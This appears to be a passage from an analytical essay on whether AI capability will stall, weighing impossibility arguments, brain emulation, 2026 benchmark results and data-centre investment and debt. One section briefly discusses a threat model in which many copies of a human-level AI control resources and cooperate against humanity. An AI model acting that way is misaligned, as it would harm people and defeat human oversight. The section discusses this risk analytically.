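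Alan Turing answered the argument from Gödel by suggesting that machines might equal human mathematicians if they shared the human capacity to make mistakes. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* disputes this. It models a machine's errors as random choices and finds that the incompleteness results still hold. But a machine doesn't have to escape those results to match people, because nobody has shown that people escape them. To see that a system's Gödel statement is true, a mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and mathematicians often don't know that for complicated systems.

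Chalmers replies to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus that AI need not be a conventional computer. Penrose still regards the brain as a physical mechanism, so engineers might build devices that exploit the quantum processes he thinks it uses. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a different kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units. Today's AI models are networks of roughly that kind, so his objection is now much weaker. Penrose's objection, if correct, would matter more, because no number of ordinary chips would be enough and developers would be spending their money on the wrong machines.

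The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block raised a different doubt, about whether a machine that behaves intelligently has a mind. Chalmers sets this doubt aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour. That seems right for a catastrophe argument, since a system that disables a power grid does the same damage whether or not it understands what it is doing.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

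The AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think general AI is mathematically impossible. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argue that a general AI would have to emulate human dialogue, and that no computer program can do this because no mathematical model can capture how people behave in a dialogue. Their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, applies similar reasoning to the human mind and body as a whole. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare the best that a machine could do to a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the weather.

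In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call the mind a complex system, meaning, among other things, that it evolves, depends on context and never settles into equilibrium. They base the formal part of their case on the claim that such systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ, or the long-run average may not exist.

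They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth across all possible gamblers grows by 5% a round. But over many rounds a typical gambler wins about as often as they lose, so their wealth is multiplied by about √(1.5 × 0.6), or 0.949, per round. After 100 rounds, the average has grown about 130-fold, while the typical gambler has about 0.5% of the original money left.

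Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning, which also relies on averages. A developer trains a model until it makes few errors on the available examples. Statistical theory then gives grounds to expect few errors on new examples, provided they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the theory does not apply here because human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so new examples will never come from the distribution the model learned.

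A natural objection is that the brain is a physical system and, by the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed the principle in 1985. Landgrebe and Smith reply that it is a conjecture. They add that a simulation needs equations and a starting state, which nobody could obtain for a brain with roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly changing surroundings. Even a perfect simulation, they say, would reproduce only one possible course of events.

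Much of this is plausible, but it doesn't establish that general AI is impossible. A system without a guarantee of success may still succeed. People also learn from past experience in a changing world, and they have what Landgrebe and Smith define as intelligence, the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they accept that a physical system can have that ability. Evolution produced such a system without any mathematical model of it. To rule out an artificial one, they would have to show that people can't build a system with an ability unless they can first model that ability adequately. This is hard to believe, because developers regularly train neural networks to do things that nobody knows how to describe in equations.

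The comparison with weather forecasts is also too weak to show that capability will hit a barrier. A forecast fails if it gets next month's weather wrong, but a machine could be a better scientist or strategist than any human without predicting what any particular human would say or do.

### The proof that learning from data is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants that human thinking is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore do it in principle. But it argues that nobody could produce such a machine by learning from data, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time.

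Van Rooij and colleagues claim that learning human-like behaviour is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a tractable method. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A method is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps is useless for all but small problems. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about a second for a problem of size 60 and about 40,000 years for one of size 100.

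Their formal problem, AI-by-Learning, features an imaginary engineer called Dr Ingenia. She can draw examples from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. A situation s is a string of n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. Ingenia must find an algorithm A, with a program no longer than some limit K, for which

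Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a random choice of behaviour would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must do better. If two of ten possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 20% of the time, and 21% could be good enough for A. Ingenia needs to succeed only with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

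The other assumptions also make Ingenia's task easier. Her data contain no errors or bias, she can use any present or future learning method, and a suitable algorithm is certain to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for real developers.

The proof is a reduction. It shows that a fast solution to Ingenia's problem would also give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In Perfect-vs-Chance, each example consists of a string x of n binary digits and a single digit y. Either some efficient program, no longer than a given limit, predicts y from x every time, or no program of that length predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. The reduction goes as follows:

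1. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to M, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Test the resulting algorithm on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best algorithm.
4. If the best algorithm does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

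If M existed, this procedure would quickly give the right answer with high probability. Hirahara's result implies that no quick procedure can do so, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M doesn't exist. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks human-like in undemanding tests. They also argue that developers can't avoid the problem by building human abilities one at a time, because a fast way to build and combine the parts would be a fast way to build the whole.

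Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a mistake in the reduction. Ingenia's method has to learn from examples of human behaviour. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and most such distributions have nothing to do with people. A method might work on human behaviour but not on these examples, in which case the second step fails. If M has to work on every distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

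Guerzhoy shows how wrong the proof is by applying it to tasks that machines can already do. Nothing in the mathematics describes human behaviour, so the same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial.

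Human behaviour is highly structured; a person's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Learning methods also have inductive biases, built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others, and a suitable bias can make a hard problem easy. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that learning it remains intractable for methods with the right biases. Guerzhoy warns against treating a hard part of human behaviour as the whole. No machine could learn to predict the messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but that isn't much evidence about intelligence.

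His reply shows that the published proof fails but, as he says, it doesn't prove that machines can learn to be human-like. Even a repaired proof might not be very reassuring, because dangerous AI wouldn't have to resemble people. The best chess programs, for example, beat humans while playing quite differently from them.

### Brain emulation and the limits of physics

Chalmers offers a positive argument that human-level AI is possible. To emulate a brain, in his sense, is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. His argument has three premises:

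1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers supports the first premise from biology. Every organ of the body seems to consist of parts that interact according to laws, and the brain seems to be no exception. Someone could reject this by holding that a non-physical mind influences the brain in ways nobody can copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical. He sees little evidence that it influences the brain in this way, but he doesn't consider the matter settled.

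The second premise is the weakest. Chalmers argues that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that a close enough simulation would emulate any machine. He adds that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems. The argument about microscopic processes shows at most that emulation is possible in principle. The objection that nobody could measure 10²⁶ particles is a good reply to anyone who infers that such emulation will soon be feasible. It is a weaker reply to emulation in general, because an emulation need only behave roughly as a person would and so might leave out most of the physical detail, as a simulation of an aircraft leaves out individual atoms. How much detail a brain emulation could leave out is an open scientific question.

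The third premise nearly follows from the definitions, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation would behave roughly as a human does. The emulation argument is therefore good evidence against an in-principle barrier below human level, but poor evidence about when AI will reach that level.

The argument from brain emulation also doesn't show that AI could exceed human intelligence. Chalmers points out that beyond a certain point, a more accurate emulation of a brain would not be more intelligent. People would need another method to go further, though emulated brains on fast hardware might help them find it. He considers whether humans might already be at or near the maximum possible intelligence, or might be able to create intelligence only up to exactly their own level. He thinks neither is very plausible, since either would be quite a coincidence.

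Physics rules out some of the wilder predictions. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined AI systems that double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. As the systems speed up, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers notes that the known laws of physics forbid this, but he finds it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

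A rough calculation supports him. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Its 86 billion or so neurons each fire at most a few hundred times a second. Even if each firing erased ten thousand bits, the brain would be erasing less than 1/20,000 of the bits that Landauer's limit allows. This suggests that energy leaves plenty of room for something better than the brain, though it doesn't show how to build it.

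### Whether present methods will stall

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun doubt that large language models will lead to human-level AI, though they don't claim that machines can never match people. Cappelen and colleagues cite Marcus as a prominent defender of the view that larger language models are unlikely to become general AI, because the ability to plan can't come from scale, and that developers need a fundamentally new design. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that systems which learn mainly from text don't acquire the understanding of the physical world that planning requires. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, quoted him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence.

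The history of AI gives some support to the claim that practical barriers will limit capability. Chalmers observed in 2010 that AI researchers had repeatedly pioneered a method, made optimistic predictions and then been disappointed. He didn't think the predictions were obviously unreasonable at the time. Developers may also run short of data, chips or power while they still have ideas to try.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad raises a doubt that applies to any method. He argues that predictions of AI systems rapidly improving themselves far beyond human intelligence rest on scientifically implausible growth assumptions, and he thinks neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism. An important part of that case is that research tends to yield diminishing returns, because researchers make the easier discoveries first and each later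 one takes more effort.

In Chalmers's example of how his proportionality thesis might fail, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, they add up to only about 21%, however many generations follow. If each generation instead gains 10%, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations.

Progress could also become extremely slow without ever reaching a ceiling. Suppose each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number, so the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. Capability then has no upper limit, but a hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. The first two gains are the same as in the pattern where gains keep halving, so nobody could tell the two patterns apart after two generations.

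Diminishing returns are a good reason to doubt a sudden explosion in capability, but a weaker reason to expect AI to stay harmless. Systems that start close to a dangerous level need only a few more gains to reach it. Developers can also make up for harder research by doing more of it. If each gain takes twice as much effort as the last, progress stays steady as long as effort keeps doubling. The no-barrier assumption would then depend heavily on the investment assumption.

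### The record up to autumn 2026

If present methods were about to stall, progress in the most capable systems should have begun to slow. Four widely used measures show no sign of a slowdown.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a best AI score of about 0.5% when it released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026. In July it reported 30.16% for a new Anthropic model in *Claude Opus 5*. In September it reported 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using its standard software for connecting models to the test.

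FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores come from different versions of the test. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These corrections alone could hardly explain so large a rise.

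METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. It found that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20%.

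In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of those tasks are long enough to defeat the best systems, so the measure can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single index. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reported the last of these scores. The rise from August 2025 was about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch had found since 2024. This steady rise is only limited evidence that capability itself is growing steadily, because, as Chalmers noted about measures of intelligence, growth that looks explosive on one scale can look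 gradual on another.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that methods had already stalled by 2026. They are weaker evidence against Marcus's claim that scale alone is not enough, because developers have changed their methods as well as their budgets, for instance by adding far more reinforcement learning. If progress needed new methods and developers found them, Marcus could be right about scale even though the barrier did not stop progress. LeCun's claim is about human-level intelligence, and benchmark scores cannot establish whether a system has reached it.

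### What benchmark gains fail to show

Landgrebe and Smith collect reasons to distrust such scores. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. The best systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after an audit of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve. The audit found that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws, and that models from several developers could reproduce some official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code to make memorisation harder, leading models scored only about 23% at its release. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gap is partly because the new problems were longer and harder.

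Memorised answers raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, but some of its faulty tests lower them by rejecting correct solutions. The audit found about 82 flawed problems among the 500. If none of those could be solved fairly, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The best models would then have seemed to level off just below 80% simply because they had almost no fairly solvable problems left.

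Other kinds of test also have weaknesses. When researchers hid incorrect options in multiple-choice tests, some commercial models could guess the missing options, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination in all settings. When AI models grade other models, they tend to favour longer answers. Landgrebe and Smith attribute these failures to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

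They claim that no machine will ever achieve general AI, but they accept that a few broken tests can't prove it. They do expect machines to fail on tests that use constantly renewed material, keep it out of training and resist optimisation, because machines can't cope with sequences that are absent from their training data.

ARC-AGI-3 partly tests that prediction, since the ARC Prize Foundation checks scores on unpublished problems. A rise from under 1% to 62.7% in six months is hard to reconcile with an inability to handle anything new. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that developers had practised on similar puzzles, so the hidden ones weren't new enough. But that reply could explain away any success unless they say in advance how different a problem must be to count as new.

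The score also depends heavily on how the test is run. On the same day that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with different connecting software, which used OpenAI-designed features to manage the model's working context, so neither figure measures the model's ability alone. The foundation said it was not claiming that the model was general AI.

Most benchmarks use tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check. A system that solves nearly all of them might still be bad at running an organisation for a year, or at noticing that it has been given the wrong problem. Catastrophe arguments depend on abilities like strategy and persuasion in the face of opposition. Good scores in mathematics and programming make it more likely that a system has those abilities, but don't demonstrate that it does.

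### Why a ceiling at the human level might not help

A barrier to superintelligence would not remove the danger, because AI systems could also be dangerous through their numbers. Cappelen and colleagues call this "supernumerosity", a term they take from Bales and colleagues. A million copies of a roughly human-level system, running around the clock, would work as many hours as about 4.2 million people on a 40-hour week. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if such systems controlled much of the economy and many weapons, strategic competition between them and people could destroy humanity.

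Adding workers can speed up a project only so much when some steps have to follow one another. If a tenth of the work can't be divided up, even a million workers can't finish it more than ten times as fast as one. A million competent physicists also might never have the idea that one great physicist has. But breaking into thousands of computer networks or running thousands of businesses is easy to divide up, so a limit at human-level capability would restrict some dangerous activities much more than others.

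Having many AI systems would not be enough to create the danger. People would also have to put the systems in charge of important resources, and the systems would have to work together against people. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than unrelated systems, since they would share the same goals and faults. A barrier to superintelligence does not settle whether they would cooperate, which is a question about the harm AI would cause if it existed.

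A technical plateau protects humanity only if it comes low enough. Cappelen and colleagues define it as a plateau at which AI is too weak to destroy humanity, either by itself or in the hands of terrorists. Systems far below human level in most respects might still help a small group make a weapon. A plateau short of superintelligence would not meet the definition if it left AI able to do that.

### What would count as evidence of a barrier

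A proof that applies to the tasks that matter would be good evidence for an in-principle barrier. It would have to describe the structure of those tasks and cover learning methods with suitable biases, as Guerzhoy demands. It would also have to explain why the same limit doesn't apply to brains. Landgrebe and Smith don't explain this convincingly. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues concerns only the task of finding human-like algorithms from data, which leaves open how evolution found one.

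A practical barrier would show up in measurements, but a flattening curve is not enough by itself, because scores on any test with a maximum flatten near the top. A better test would use problems that developers hadn't seen and on which people still did much better than machines. If scores on that test stopped rising while training compute and research effort kept growing, the evidence for a barrier would be stronger. For example, METR could add tasks that take people several months, and then find that the best systems from every developer remained limited to tasks that take people two or three days while their effective compute grew a hundredfold.

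If AI systems built with one method stopped improving, the stall might be evidence only against that method. The case for a deeper limit would be stronger if systems with a different design stalled at the same point. The comparison would have to include developers' best systems, because scores for public models could level off if companies stopped releasing their strongest ones. It would also have to cover a period in which spending didn't fall, since a shortage of money can slow progress.

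## The case that investment will fall short

Even if no scientific barrier exists, AI could stop improving because developers run out of money. Each improvement in a model takes far more compute than the last, so developers need more and more money. They can get it only from customers, or from investors who expect customers to pay later. People who expect a shortfall doubt that customers will pay enough, and think that investors could lose patience quickly.

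### What a million times more compute buys

Optimists usually cite scaling laws as a reason to expect better models. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay by Toby Ord, treats the same laws as evidence of very poor returns. The laws predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. In a typical law, loss L falls as training compute C grows, according to

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

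To halve the loss, a developer must multiply compute by a factor k for which k^(−0.05) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million. Ord points to a well-known graph in which loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a million-fold. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 11%.

If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, each halving of a model's loss would take ten years. At constant prices, a developer that had spent $100 million on a model would need about $100 trillion to halve its loss, which is not far below the world's yearly output. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would make the real cost much lower, but it seems unlikely that they would offset the million-fold increase in compute that each halving requires. Ord told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that developers had already halved the error once, but that if they tried to halve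 it twice more, "probably it's game over".

The usual reply is that customers pay for finished work rather than low loss, and a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase how much work gets finished. Ord's own model of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, illustrates this. As summarized in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), the model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. An agent with a 1% chance of failing per minute has less than a 1% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Reducing the chance of failing to 0.5% per minute raises the chance of success to about 9%.

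Nobody can reliably calculate how much a given fall in loss reduces such failures, so the reply doesn't prove that scaling will keep yielding returns. But it does show that the scaling law is a poor guide to revenue. METR's time horizons grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while loss can't have fallen nearly that much. The way to find out whether customers value the gains enough is to look at what they pay.

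### What the data centres have to earn

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet do much of the building. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that their combined capital expenditure exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In October the four companies planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

If the firms spend $725 billion and write it off over five years, the cost is $145 billion a year. At a gross margin of 50%, direct costs take up half of revenue, so the firms would need $290 billion of yearly revenue if the write-off were their only direct cost. Electricity would raise that figure. If the equipment lasted only three years, they would need about $483 billion, though buildings last far longer than chips, which would lower the figure.

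That revenue would cover only the firms' 2026 spending. If they spent the same amount every year, they would eventually be depreciating five years of purchases at once and would need $1.45 trillion in revenue a year.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that appeared in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). That is about $67 billion at a yearly rate, which brings the two companies' combined annualised revenue to about $117 billion, or 40% of what the example requires.

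This comparison is rough. The data centres also run search, advertising and ordinary cloud computing, which help pay for them, but only part of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn reaches the data centres' owners. Annualised revenue is also an unaudited projection. OpenAI calculates it from current subscriptions and recent usage projected over a year. Its actual revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year. Mint's *The AI boom now runs on debt* (2026) notes that the annualised figure OpenAI gave investors for September was $20 billion lower than one that had circulated a few weeks earlier.

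Cloud revenue growth is a more favourable sign. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and revenue from Microsoft's Azure rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to the Israeli outlet Ynet's *Alphabet missed forecasts and burned cash at a high rate*. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Tech giants lost $900 billion in value because of AI*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Together, the three businesses took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, an increase of $157 billion at a yearly rate.

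A year earlier, the four firms were spending $113 billion a quarter, or about $450 billion a year. Under the assumptions above, that spending required about $180 billion of new yearly revenue. The extra cloud revenue came close to that amount, although some of it was unrelated to AI and some came from developers that the cloud companies had themselves funded. Spending has since nearly doubled, so to keep up, cloud revenue will have to rise by close to twice as many dollars over the next year as it did over the last.

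Customers will keep spending more on AI only if it earns or saves them money. Mint cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which almost nine in ten firms used AI but only 37% saw any effect on earnings, the same share as the year before. But some customers clearly think AI is worth the price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months.

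### The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are in very different financial positions. In the table, OpenAI's figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and Hindustan Times. Anthropic's come from The Irish Times, PYMNTS, Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* and Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026).

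| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash and similar assets | Over $130 billion (September) | About $132 billion (June) |
| Commitments to buy computing | About $750 billion by 2030 | Close to $800 billion over a decade |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion (latest funding round) | $1.76 trillion (first day of trading, November) |

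OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects its spending to exceed its income by $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast. It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even though it expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*, adds that OpenAI projected a total shortfall of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030 in a July presentation. That is about twice what the company had in September, so it will have to raise much more money.

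Investors have become less eager to supply capital. OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had raised only about $15 billion by early December, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). Its annualised revenue hardly changed in October and November, which left it nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that this was largely due to customers' lukewarm response to a new model, GPT-6.2.

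Anthropic's finances are stronger than its headline losses suggest. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could exchange for shares (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). The notes gained value as the company did, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of close to $1 billion. It also took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over the half-year, though its growth slowed in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

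These results count against the claim that frontier developers inevitably lose money. They also suggest that OpenAI's poor autumn may have been due more to competition than to weak demand for AI. But Anthropic still depends on future growth. Its computing commitments average about $80 billion a year, more than its current revenue, and a quarter of that revenue comes from five customers.

### Debt and confidence

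Until 2024, the largest technology firms paid for data centres mostly out of profits from their other businesses. Some now spend more than those businesses can supply. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after running costs and capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left.

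Borrowing fills part of the gap. The investor Howard Marks, whose November memo is the subject of Asianet Newsable's *Howard Marks Calls AI Exposure A 'Fault Line' Running Through Portfolios* (2026), cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies had issued nearly $600 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. According to the Swedish outlet Realtid, in *Leveraged AI boom threatens the world's markets*, the largest data-centre operators now account for 10% of the bonds that companies with good credit ratings issue worldwide, up from less than 1% in 2024. In October 2025 the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said that the boom ran mainly on shareholders' money, so a fall in prices need not spread to the rest of the financial system, but the growth in borrowing has weakened that reassurance.

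Some of the money invested in AI also returns to the investor as sales. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer then fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its future orders. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026) warns against adding these sums together because they measure different things.

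Companies that rely on borrowing need lenders to stay confident. A lender may refuse to refinance a sound project if it expects other lenders to pull out, so funding can disappear faster than the technology's prospects change. Investors were nervous in late 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index weighted towards technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price soon after trading began, but by 3 December they were 45% above it. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large technology company to cut capital expenditure within six months, up from 30% in October, according to Kommersant's *Debts are growing beyond reason*. Only 16% wanted companies to invest more.

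Still, companies have a reason to keep spending even when their directors suspect it is too much. Mint compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Companies lose money if they overinvest, but they could lose their market if they hold back while rivals spend. This supports the investment assumption as long as companies can raise funds. But if a few of them cut back, the rest would have less reason to continue, so spending could also fall quickly.

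By early December 2026, investment had not begun to fall generally. Mint reports Fitch, the credit-rating agency, as saying that markets expected the five largest data-centre operators to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, up from $772 billion in 2026. *Three cloud giants plan more capital spending*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reports that Alphabet had already committed to $924 billion of future purchases and said its spending would rise significantly. Marks thought that whether AI would justify trillions of dollars in spending was "largely a matter of faith", though he didn't conclude that AI was a bubble.

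The rate of growth is harder to sustain than the level of spending. If the four largest firms kept raising capital expenditure by 84% a year, they would spend about $8.4 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of current US output. Growth will therefore have to slow within a few years, even without a panic. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. On that view, an advance like the one developers made in the six years after ChatGPT might take another 20 to 25 years.

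A crash would also have to be very deep to return spending to its pre-boom level. If the four firms halved their capital expenditure, they would still spend about $365 billion a year, compared with about $250 billion in 2024. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and running finished models each use about a third of the electricity that goes to AI. In a slump, a developer could protect its largest training run by cutting back elsewhere, though running finished models is what brings in revenue.

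### Power, chips, data and latency

Money helps only if there is something to buy. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, the 2024 analysis that Shah and colleagues cited in support of continued scaling, asked whether training compute could physically keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four possible limits:

- Power. A large training run needs as much electricity as a city, and power stations and transmission lines take years to build.
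- Chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and expanding them means expanding the supply of memory and the capacity to package the parts together.
- Data. Larger models need more examples to learn from, and people have written only so much text.
- Latency. A model processes data in steps that must follow one another, and signals take time to travel between chips. Beyond some point, adding chips no longer lets a developer finish a larger run in the same number of months.

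Epoch AI found a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 feasible. According to The Decoder, that means a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, with power and chips as the main obstacles. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's later estimate of what this would take. If trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw nine gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

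Companies kept paying for more computing through 2026, but the supply of chips grew less than fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply would have to grow 1.6-fold each year, or about 6.6-fold over four years. Developers can concentrate their chips on one run to achieve this for a while, but not indefinitely.

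Data centres have taken longer to build as they have grown. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a data centre with about 100,000 chips typically takes one to two years to build, while Meta's planned Hyperion site, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because of late deliveries of computing capacity.

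Supplying data centres with electricity has become a political problem as well as an engineering one. According to Mint, data centres added $9.3 billion in one year to the cost of reserving power capacity in PJM, a grid region in the eastern United States. In November 2026, most of the US states that voted on measures favouring data centres rejected the measures.

Data is still scarce, though the shortage has changed form. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that developers will run out of natural text around the end of the decade. Reinforcement learning needs less of this text because the model learns from its own attempts, but the essay points to signs that current versions of the method mostly bring out abilities a model already has. Latency seems the least pressing of the four limits.

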